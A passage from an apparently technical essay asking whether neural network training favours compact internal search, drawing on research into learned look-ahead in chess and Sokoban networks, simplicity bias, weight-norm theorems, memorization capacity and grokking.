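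The exchange reduces total computation only if the player makes enough moves. Suppose the original training took as much computation as a billion moves' worth of search. Training ten times as much adds nine billion moves' worth and saves 14/15 of the search on each move, so the extra training breaks even after about 9.6 billion moves. This is the same trade as filling the table of locks in advance, except that the network also learns to handle positions that did not come up in training.

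Jones's rate measures computation, not description length. The extra training went into larger networks in some cases and in others into longer runs, which add no parameters. Hex on a small board is also unusual because the best networks played it perfectly.

Later results give reason to doubt that the same exchange rate holds in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that extra training improved play much more slowly in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex experiments. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a chess network called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search, which took some 30 times as long per move. That is roughly 200 points for a tenfold increase in time, within the range of 137 to 469 that Braun measured. None of these figures is a new estimate of the exchange rate, but it probably varies, since the returns to training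 differ between games and the returns to search fall as search grows.

### Looking ahead without a supplied search

In all these engines, programmers wrote the search. A trained network might also learn to look ahead by itself. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that suggests moves to Leela, with the engine's own search switched off. They found three signs of look-ahead:

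- Changing the network's internal activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose.
- Some parts of the network carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones.
- A simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, in positions with a single best line.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the 2024 tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. So finding a look-ahead mechanism does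 not guarantee that it controls the network's choice of move.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays strongly with 15 layers and one pass per move. It won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. These wins alone do not show how much of its strength comes from look-ahead and how much from heuristics.

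The Sokoban agents discussed earlier are a useful comparison because their networks can carry a plan from one move to the next. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. They showed that training rewarded the agent's habit of walking in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. They also got the network to work on much larger levels than those it had trained on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism by which a recurrent Sokoban network plans.

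### Whether compression explains the look-ahead

The chess results show that a transformer, which has no loop, can learn to look ahead. But nobody selected these networks for being small, and networks may learn to look ahead in chess, as in Sokoban, just because it improves their play.

Another reason Leela's network might look ahead is that it was trained to predict the distribution of moves a tree search chose, and carrying out part of a search may improve those predictions. The Sokoban agents learned from rewards for solving levels, so they are better evidence that planning can arise without a search to imitate. But their habit of walking in circles suggests that they lacked computing time, and does not show whether they lacked storage.

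Cruz's results bear more directly on compactness. The network used similar mechanisms for moves at different distances in the future, as one would expect if it had learned a general procedure for looking ahead. But a transformer may have to store several copies of that procedure in different layers. The network also relies on look-ahead more in some positions than in others, so the procedure has not replaced the network's large body of heuristics.

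To separate the two explanations, researchers could train networks of different sizes until they play equally well, then measure how much each relies on look-ahead. If limited capacity pushes networks towards search, the smaller ones should rely on it more. Researchers could also vary the penalty on large weights while keeping network size fixed. If the use of look-ahead depends only on how much it improves play, neither size nor the penalty should affect it much, provided every network has enough layers to carry it out.

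The 4,096-byte contests select for brevity, and their programmers write chess engines that search. This supports the claim that the strongest very short chess programs search, at least when they have seconds to compute each move. It is weaker evidence about training, because the programmers already knew how to write a search, whereas training has to find one by small improvements. A 15-layer network also could not run an engine like 4ku in a single pass, since it would run out of serial steps almost at once. A chess network could therefore hold billions of bits even if its training favors brevity, because the shortest good programs may need more serial steps than the network has.

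## What kind of simplicity neural network training favours

Lucius Bushnaq suggested to Vendrov that a preference for small weights amounts to a preference for short programs. Recent theorems partly settle whether this is true. In a network that can run the same weights repeatedly, the smallest weights that compute a function correspond to its shortest program, but in a network without loops they correspond more closely to its smallest circuit. A search procedure can be a very short program and still require an enormous circuit.

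The theorems describe the best possible networks, though, and training may not find those. Experiments give a better idea of what ordinary networks favour.

### Random networks and simple functions

Neural networks favour simple functions even before training. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits specifies each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

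Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. If all the functions were equally likely, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no function twice. The researchers estimated each function's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, from how much a standard compression method shortened its 128-bit string. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, halving with each extra bit of complexity. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found a similar exponential bias in 2018, which hardly changed when they drew the weights from a different distribution.

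As complexity rises, the number of functions grows at about the same rate as the probability of each one falls. A particular 10-bit function is about 1,024 times as likely as a particular 20-bit function, but there are about 1,024 times as many 20-bit functions. An untrained network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function of either complexity, and the training data can determine which it learns.

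Suppose the right function has a complexity of 20 bits, and each wrong function gets any given training example right half the time. After *m* examples, the wrong functions that still fit have a combined probability of about 2⁻ᵐ, while the right function keeps its original 2⁻²⁰. The right function becomes the most likely result after little more than 20 examples. If all 2¹²⁸ functions started out equally likely, a network would need to be trained on all 128 cases.

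Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. When they weakened the bias by spreading the initial weights eight times as widely, the networks made many more mistakes on simple functions. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. A very strong preference for simplicity can therefore still be too weak to outweigh the number of complex alternatives.

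This is strong evidence of a bias towards simple behaviour, but little evidence of how the networks produce that behaviour. Two networks that give the same 128 answers count as the same function here, even if one stores the answers and the other computes them.

The bias could still favour search indirectly. Suppose the robot trains on half of the possible trips across a map. A policy that also finds short routes for the other half has a much shorter description than one that moves at random on those trips. A strong simplicity bias would favour the first policy, but the network could implement it with search, heuristics or a large table.

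The exponential rule that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found only sets an upper limit on a function's probability. It implies that complex functions are rare, but some simple functions may be rare too. A simple policy that takes many steps to compute could be rare, since a network with ten layers may have few ways to compute it.

### Double descent

A network with few weights has to find regularities because it has no room for anything else. A network with far more weights than training examples can fit almost anything, yet it can still find regularities. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to a standard set of images. Ordinary networks learned to reproduce almost all of the labels. When trained with the correct labels, the same networks also did well on new images, so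 something other than a lack of room must have led them to the regularities.

As a network grows, its error on new examples often follows a pattern called double descent. The error first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A larger network has more ways to fit its training examples, and some of them are simpler than any available to a smaller network. Similarly, a curve with only ten adjustable numbers may have to swing wildly to pass through ten points, while a curve with a thousand can pass through them smoothly.

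Hubinger, writing as evhub, used double descent to argue that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones. If he is right, the pressure towards compressed policies may persist as networks grow, because training may favour simple solutions even when a network has ample spare capacity.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers often stop training before a network fits every example, and the rise in the middle of the curve may then disappear, so that larger networks do steadily better. Many also penalize large weights throughout training, so simplicity does more than break ties between networks that fit equally well.

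Double descent also doesn't show which kind of simplicity training favours. Belkin, who described the pattern with colleagues in 2019, attributes it to training picking the smoothest function that fits the data. A function can be smooth without having a short program, and vice versa.

### How much room a function takes up

Wentworth's compactness argument is that a procedure which fixes fewer weights fills more of the space of possible weight settings, which could explain simplicity bias. The volume hypothesis, a similar idea from research on generalization, is that among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more space than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find them mainly because they make up most of that space.

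*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a direct test called "Guess & Check", which redraws all of a network's weights at random until the network fits the training data well enough. On very simple tasks, networks found this way generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that, among seven-input functions that fit the training data, gradient descent reached each one about as often as random sampling would. They acknowledge that gradient descent may add its own biases.

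Other experiments with random sampling produced networks that generalized poorly. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the conflicting experiments had used training sets of different sizes. They estimated how common each combination of training and test accuracy is among the possible settings of simplified "binary" networks. Gradient methods generalized better than random sampling, but their advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew.

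Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network in which each layer is a matrix. The hypothesis holds when the network is deep compared with its width. It fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, and gradient descent must then supply the preference for solutions that generalize. Vendrov's counterexample to Nesov was a network made of a single square matrix, about as shallow as a network can be, so Vendrov's doubts and Nesov's claim may each be right for different networks.

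Even where the volume hypothesis holds, it implies that training favours functions that generalize, not necessarily procedures with short code. Wentworth's version depends on how many weights a procedure needs, which can differ greatly between networks with and without loops.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes the link between weights and programs exact for one type of network. The theorem is about transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of some smallest step δ. Take all the networks of this type that compute a function *f*, and choose the one with the smallest weight norm. If the norm is the sum of the squared weights and we measure it in units of δ², then for complex functions

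smallest norm ≈ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*).

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K*(*f*) grows. Standard weight decay shrinks the sum of squared weights. Every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to this sum, so the smallest norm is in effect a count of non-zero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network can be written as a program that lists its non-zero weights. Each weight's value takes only a few bits, but if there are *n* such weights, each position takes about log₂ *n* bits to record. The whole network therefore has a description of about *n* log₂ *n* bits, and its function cannot be much more complex than that. In the other direction, the choice of which weights are non-zero stores the program's bits, and a fixed set of extra weights reads those bits and runs the program, one step per loop.

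On the 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the robot's search program and map took about a million bits. A looped network could hold them in about 50,000 non-zero weights by this formula, plus the fixed part. An irregular table of two trillion bits, stored just as densely, would need about 49 billion. Weight decay would therefore strongly favour the program, as Bushnaq suggested.

However, the theorem is only about the smallest possible network, and Musat does not analyse how training moves towards it. No training method can find that network in every case, because that would give a way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do reliably. The theorem also doesn't resolve the problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised, which is that gradient descent may have no gradual path to a search procedure because half of one may be useless.

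The norm also ignores running time. For sorting, the smallest network might try every order of the list in turn, much like bogosort. The theorem therefore supports the premise of the compression argument, but in a form that strengthens the bogosort objection. In practice, the time available for training would rule out such a network.

Weight decay is also only one influence on what a network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Zhang's networks generalized almost as well with weight decay and two similar techniques switched off. Musat notes that random noise, early stopping and other features of training can also keep weights small, to varying degrees.

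The volume argument does not extend the result from the smallest network to typical ones. Musat considers ever larger looped networks with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. These results are partial, and other ways of choosing weights may behave differently.

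Halving a function's probability for each unit of norm would also penalise complex functions too little. Functions with a complexity of 1,024 bits need a norm of only about 102, so each would lose a factor of 2¹⁰², but there are roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. Complex functions would dominate, whereas in the seven-input networks their greater number and lower individual probability cancelled out. A larger penalty per unit of norm only moves the problem to functions of higher complexity.

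### Small weights and small circuits

Many networks have no loop, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proves a looser result for ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot's measure is roughly the sum of the sizes of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the output.

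If this total is *R*, about *R*²/ε² of the network's connections are enough to reproduce its output with an error of at most ε. For example, if *R* is 10 and the acceptable error is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the network is. A small *R* therefore implies a small circuit. Jacot also shows how to build a ResNet with a small *R* from a small circuit, so minimizing *R* leads to a circuit of nearly minimal size.

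The guarantee only limits the number of gates to about the square of the smallest possible number. If the best circuit for a task has 20,000 gates, the result could have 400 million, enough for a large lookup table. Jacot suspects the gap is much smaller for functions whose intermediate steps vary smoothly. The measure also differs from ordinary weight decay, and nobody has proved that gradient descent minimizes it.

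Jacot also points out that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs on tasks where running the program takes many more steps than its description has bits. Search is a clear case, because it repeats a few instructions many times.

### The price of a loop

Suppose one round of a search takes *c* gates and the search needs *T* rounds. A looped network stores the round once, using about *c* gates plus a few to decide when to stop. A network without loops needs a separate copy for each round, which takes about *cT* gates.

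If a set of heuristics does the same job with *h* gates, the looped search is smaller whenever *c* is less than *h*, but the unrolled search is smaller only if *T* is less than *h*/*c*. If *c* is 2,000 gates per round and *h* is 100,000 gates, the looped search is 50 times smaller than the heuristics. The unrolled search is the same size as the heuristics at 50 rounds and 20 times larger at 1,000 rounds.

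This is why critics object that search is not compact in a network without loops. Transformers are a partial exception because they apply the same weights to every piece of their input. But they do this all at once, so a step that depends on the result of the previous step still needs new weights. Recurrent networks can reuse their weights for successive steps.

The robot's breadth-first search shows how much each kind of sharing saves. Suppose the rule that computes a square's number from its neighbours' numbers takes 100 gates.

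| Network | Copies of the rule | Gates stored, 8 by 8 grid, 40 rounds | Gates stored, 1,000 by 1,000 grid, 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared weights | One for every square in every round | 256,000 | 50 trillion |
| Weights shared across squares | One for every round | 4,000 | 50 million |
| Weights shared across squares and rounds | One | 100 | 100 |

On the small grid, a network that shares weights across squares can build all 40 rounds without becoming too large. This may be why some networks without loops can still learn to plan on small boards. On the large grid, only the looped network keeps the description of the search short. It saves storage but no time, because it still has to carry out all 500,000 rounds.

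Musat counts a language model's written reasoning as looping. He cites proofs that, given enough text, such reasoning lets a transformer perform any computation, even with weights of fixed precision. The construction in the theorem needs changes for this case because the model has to turn its internal state into symbols after each pass, but Musat expects the result to hold for most looped designs that can run any program.

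For a model that writes thousands of words before it answers, the storage a search needs is therefore closer to *c* than to *cT*. However, much of a language model's training is spent predicting existing text, with one pass for each prediction. In that part of training, a long internal search still needs many layers.

### Smoothness instead of brevity

Ordinary networks may favour functions whose output varies little, rather than short programs or small circuits. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measure a network's complexity by adding up every rise and fall in its output along a straight line from one training example to another. By this measure, a steady climb from 0 to 1 scores 1. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back ten times scores 20, even though the Python code `x%1` describes it in three characters.

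The standard type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, favours functions with low scores. To find out when this helps, Teney and colleagues used a computer to design new types of neuron for particular tasks. For classifying images, the best new neurons were almost no better than ReLUs. For several other kinds of task, the new neurons outperformed ReLUs by helping networks learn functions that varied more.

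Arithmetic shows most clearly that a function can have a short description without being smooth. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27 needs one line of code, but the answer repeatedly rises and drops back as the numbers increase. Networks with new activation functions learned this task about ten times as fast as networks with ReLUs, and the activation functions designed for tasks of this kind were wave-like. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, a single new activation function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. Changing the activation function does not change the length of the program for a task, so program length cannot explain the difference.

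The bias can also lead a network to the wrong feature. In another test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. Networks with ReLUs relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Neurons designed for the photographs made the networks rely more on them. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the network's design and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent.

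A preference for smoothness may work against search. In a maze, closing one passage can reverse the best first move, so a good policy's output can change abruptly when its input changes slightly. Dong and colleagues' environment was an extreme case. Its best policy could be written in 20 characters of code but had more than two million linear pieces. Such policies may be hard for ReLU networks to learn for the same reason that remainders are.

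More training data can overcome this kind of bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts this from the minimum description length principle, because with enough examples a complex rule can save more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the description of the rule. If it takes 5,000 bits more to describe than a simple rule but saves a tenth of a bit on each example, it gives the shorter total beyond 50,000 examples.

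Tom Marty and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was above or below 5, and could use its shape, its colour or a small watermark. The colour was easy to use but unreliable. The network could use the watermarks only by memorizing a list of random patterns, which is like storing a lookup table. As the training set grew, networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicted.

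This supports the idea that networks weigh complexity against accuracy in something like bits. But the researchers estimated each rule's complexity from a learner's prediction errors as it saw more examples. Their bits therefore measure how hard a rule is for that learner to learn, and a rule with short code could still require many bits. The compression argument needs such an estimate for search procedures, and the experiment did not include any.

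### Doubts about Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler explanation. Classical learning theory supports a version of it. If a training method chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions, its performance on the training data is a reliable guide to its performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this requirement applies to the class as a whole. A class of ten functions meets it even if all ten are extremely complicated.

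Explanations of deep learning usually appeal instead to a preference for simple individual functions within an enormous class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data. They argue that calling it "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method. Intuitions about simplicity can also be unreliable. In their example, the curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number, α, but for any number of points, these curves can divide some set of that size into two groups in every possible way.

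Musat proves a bound for individual networks. If a looped network fits all its training data, its error rate on new examples is probably below its description length in bits divided by the number of training examples. With 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size and ten million examples, the main term of the bound is about 8%. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds of this general type are useful only when a compact network fits the data, and that the existence of such a network is a fact about the data that still needs explaining.

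Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises a related doubt about the seven-input experiments. Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method considers every possible program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks with a simplicity bias resemble it. Sterkenburg replies that the method's proven reliability comes from giving some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. Any prediction method also favours short descriptions in some code. The match between networks and one compression method is interesting, but he sees it only as a starting point for asking which data suit that bias.

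The lack of a justification for Occam's razor does little to weaken the compression argument, which only needs training to favour short descriptions, not correct ones. A more serious problem is that the length of a description depends on the code used to write it. Exhaustive search is about as simple as a procedure can be when complexity is measured by the number of non-zero weights in a looped network, but the policy it produces may be one of the most complex when complexity is measured by how abruptly the policy's output changes.

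## Whether large networks are short of capacity

Limited capacity could push a network towards short procedures, whatever kind of simplicity training favours. Hubinger and colleagues listed this as one of their three channels for simplicity bias. Vendrov thought this channel had little effect. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, he described current models as massively over-parameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data.

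Some large networks are short of capacity, the amount of arbitrary information a network can store, but not all are. Whether a network is short depends on how much it can store and how much it would have to memorize. The image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained had room to memorize random labels for almost all their training images, whereas a language model may train on a thousand times more information than it can store.

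### Measuring capacity with random data

Ordinary text is a poor test of capacity because a network can predict some text that it has not stored. A model that gives the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorized the answer or calculated it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training transformers on random tokens. Tokens are the units of text, usually words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

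Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits they would need to encode the sequences using the network's predictions. They would still need 704 bits per sequence if the network had learned nothing, and almost none if it had memorized everything. The total number of bits saved is the amount of information the network has stored.

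The networks memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount stored levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took that level as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, since networks might store more with better training. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

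Morris and colleagues then trained networks on real text. The networks memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. When the dataset exceeded that capacity, they stored less about individual passages and became better at predicting new text. One explanation the researchers mention is that a network without room for separate examples has to rely on what the examples have in common. Hubinger and colleagues expected limited capacity to have this effect, although the networks here learned general patterns in text, not necessarily a search procedure.

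This study did not directly measure the capacity of a large model, but it used its capacity estimate to predict how well an observer could tell whether a passage had been in a model's training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of three sizes, the predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The close match gives some reason to apply the estimate to larger models.

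Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each weight is rounded to 8 bits. They counted facts, such as the capital of the United States, that a model could retrieve and use in other tasks. Storing a fact in a usable form may well take more room than storing a fixed sequence.

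Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained to memorize a random label for each input. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and both make memorizing harder. They also counted only the information in the labels, although a network must use some of its weights to tell the inputs apart. Measured capacity therefore depends on the training method and on what researchers count, as well as on the number of weights.

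### How much a network would have to memorize

Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which they put at about 7 terabytes, or 56 trillion bits. That is about 3.7 bits per token, which is plausible if English carries about one bit per character and a typical token has about four characters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 29 billion bits, or about 1/1,900 of the information in its training text.

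A parameter stores about as many bits as a token carries, so a language model reaches its capacity after roughly one token per parameter. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2025 that contemporary language models were trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter. Nesov is therefore wrong, for models like these, that a network can memorize almost all of its training data.

Much larger models come closer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model of that size could store about 5.8 trillion bits, or a tenth of the same 15 trillion tokens. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. The total number of weights is still the better guide to capacity, because Li found that it is a better predictor than the number in use of how many facts such a model has learned.

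A network can have much more capacity than a small policy needs. The robot's table for one 8 by 8 map takes at most 8,064 bits. One of the networks in the random-token experiments had 235,000 parameters and a capacity of 927,000 bits, enough for the tables of about 115 maps. Even at the lower rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, it could store more than 20. But if the robot trained on a million different maps, the tables would take about eight billion bits, and the same network could store almost none of them.

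| Network | Capacity in bits | Bits to memorize | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, one map, 235,000 parameters | 927,000 | 8,064 | All |
| Counter game with heaps of up to a million, 667,000 parameters | 2.6 million | 2 million | All |
| Robot, a million maps, 235,000 parameters | 927,000 | 8.1 billion | 0.01% |
| Chess transformer, 270 million parameters | 970 million | 107 billion | 0.9% |
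| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 29 billion | 56 trillion | 0.05% |
| Language model, 1.6 trillion parameters, same text | 5.8 trillion | 56 trillion | 10% |

The last three rows assume 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure extrapolated from much smaller networks. At 2 bits per parameter, the shares would be a little more than half as large, and all three networks would still have far too little capacity.

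However, a network that has no room to memorize its training data may still have plenty of room for heuristics. A million bits of heuristics would take up about 280,000 of the smaller language model's 8 billion parameters, or 0.0035%.

Limited capacity may still create a slight pressure to save space, because a model that cannot store all its training text could use any freed space to store more of it. Replacing the million bits of heuristics with a 2,000-bit search procedure would make room for about 33,000 more facts of 30 bits each. Training would favour this exchange only if the extra facts improved the model's predictions by more than any loss from giving up the heuristics. Rare facts improve very few predictions, and a search might not fit into the available layers, so training could easily favour keeping the heuristics.

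### How far language models can shrink

In a 2022 comment on the post by johnswentworth, Vendrov also argued against the claim that training tends to find policies that leave many weights free. If that were true, he wrote, engineers should be able to distil a model like GPT-3, meaning train a smaller network to imitate it, to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. He thought that in practice they could achieve perhaps a twofold reduction before performance fell dramatically, and concluded that most of the parameters must be essential.

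Lucius Bushnaq replied that a twofold reduction is already a lot. If half of the directions in which the weights can move have no effect on behaviour, an enormous share of the possible weight settings produce the same policy. He also doubted that each of these free directions corresponds to a weight that engineers could remove. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount is a free direction, but deleting either weight changes the output. Pruning removes individual weights, so it can also underestimate how much freedom a network has.

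A network's description length can also differ from its parameter count, because quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Morris and colleagues mention recent work in which language models kept much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter, more than an eightfold reduction from 16 bits. But part of that saving comes from removing unused precision. If a full network holds 3.6 bits of information per parameter, an ideal code could shrink a 16-bit version to less than a quarter of its size without losing anything. The quantization result shows that the weights of such models can be described in fewer bits than their files take up, but not that the models' behaviour comes from a short general procedure.

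Newer small models are a better test of how much capacity a skill requires. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on difficult mathematics and programming problems.

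The tenfold reduction that Vendrov did not see in 2022 has since happened for some skills. Developers achieved it with new models and better training, not just by compressing an old network. In Maxwell's terms, these results show that the skills were compressible, but not that the older networks had compressed them.

Models have not become more compact in the same way at storing facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity about facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year an institution was founded. Storing the exact year takes about nine bits even if a model can narrow it down to a range of about 500 years. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models did not score significantly higher than older models of the same size. The estimated improvement was 0.0013 a month, compared with the 0.0129 expected if facts had followed the same trend as other capabilities.

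We would expect this if models were short of room for facts. It does not prove that they are, because a model may also fail to learn a fact that appeared too few times in its training text. *VibeThinker-3B* proposes a similar division, in which reasoning with checkable answers fits into a compact core while broad knowledge needs many parameters.

Vendrov may have been right about GPT-3 as a whole, since much of what a language model learns has no short description. The evidence is much weaker for its reasoning, which might need only a small part of the network. That part could include a search procedure, but good results from a small model do not show which procedure it uses. Even a very compact language model has room for a vast number of heuristics. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can store about 11 billion bits, more than five million times the length of the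 robot's search program.

### Grokking and the size of weights

Researchers can study the choice between memorizing and computing more directly in tasks where a network has room to do either. In one such task, modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It can memorize the answers to the pairs in its training data, or it can learn a method that works for all 12,769 possible pairs.

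Networks sometimes reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs while still failing on new ones, then start getting the new pairs right after much more training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain grokking as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes the training pairs and one that computes the answer. They call these mechanisms circuits, in a looser sense than the logic-gate circuits discussed earlier. Training rewards the network for giving the right answers higher scores, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. The more efficient mechanism is the one that gives the same scores with smaller weights.

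The network memorizes first because memorizing is quicker to learn in this setting. Once the general mechanism begins to form, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening that mechanism and weakening the memorizing one. Accuracy on new pairs then rises.

The explanation also implies that the outcome depends on the amount of data. A memorizing mechanism needs larger weights for every example it adds, whereas a general mechanism handles new examples at no extra cost. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples, and the general method above it. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers in several ways:

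- **Efficiency.** They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on the general method needed the same weights however many examples they had.
- **Reversal.** They trained networks on every pair until they were perfect, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing and their accuracy on the full test fell to almost zero. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.
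- **Mixtures.** They ran 200 networks with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six ended with partial success on new pairs. One of these had an accuracy of 83%.

The reversal was predicted in advance, so it is strong evidence for the explanation. It also shows that training can favor a general method even when a network is not short of capacity. These networks had enough capacity to memorize their training pairs, and had already done so, but weight decay still made them replace the stored answers.

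Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without it, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also point out that the sharp change depends on there being only two kinds of mechanism, with nothing in between. A language model has many mechanisms that each contribute something, so it may show no such change.

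Vendrov accepted that weight decay can replace memorization with a general algorithm, and cited an example from this research. His distinction between small weights and short programs doesn't matter for modular addition, because the general algorithm is shorter than a table of the answers and also uses weights more efficiently.

But researchers who examined such networks found that they use trigonometry, not search. The networks represent numbers as angles, so adding two numbers is like turning the hand of a clock twice, and a sum above 112 wraps around to the start. A search would try each of the 113 possible answers and check whether it fits.

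### Small networks that generalize at once

If a lack of capacity forced networks to generalize, a network with spare capacity should memorize first. Song and Ye tested this with modular division, in which the network receives *a* and *b* and must find the number *c* for which *b* × *c* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by a prime number *p*. They used ten primes from 97 to 139, training on half of the possible pairs and testing on the other half. They trained two-layer transformers in a wide range of sizes and ran each combination of size and prime ten times.

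For each size and prime, they measured how many passes through the training data a network took to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems, and how many it took to memorize random labels with the same amount of information as the answers in the training data. They needed random labels to measure memorization because a network that learns division may compute some answers while it memorizes others.

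The smallest networks learned neither the training answers nor the general method. Somewhat larger ones learned to divide new numbers as soon as they had learned the training pairs. Only networks above a certain size memorized first and generalized later, and having enough capacity to store the training answers was not sufficient for this to happen.

For the prime 107, there are 5,671 training pairs. Each answer carries 6.77 bits by the researchers' measure, so memorizing them all takes about 38,000 bits. A network with 137,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of 108,000 bits, nearly three times as much, yet it generalized without any delay in at least one of its ten runs. At 145,000 parameters, all ten runs showed a delay, though the shortest lasted only one pass through the data. The capacity figures are rough because Song and Ye measured bits per parameter in much smaller networks.

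Their explanation is that memorizing takes a small network longer than learning to divide. The time to memorize depends mainly on *f*, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Over the range they measured, it was approximately

12.07 × *e*^(11.1*f*) passes through the data.

Memorizing takes about 3,100 passes when the data would fill half of the network's capacity, and about 37 when it would fill a tenth. Larger networks also learn division faster, but the time they need to memorize falls more steeply. Above some size, they memorize faster than they learn division, and grokking begins.

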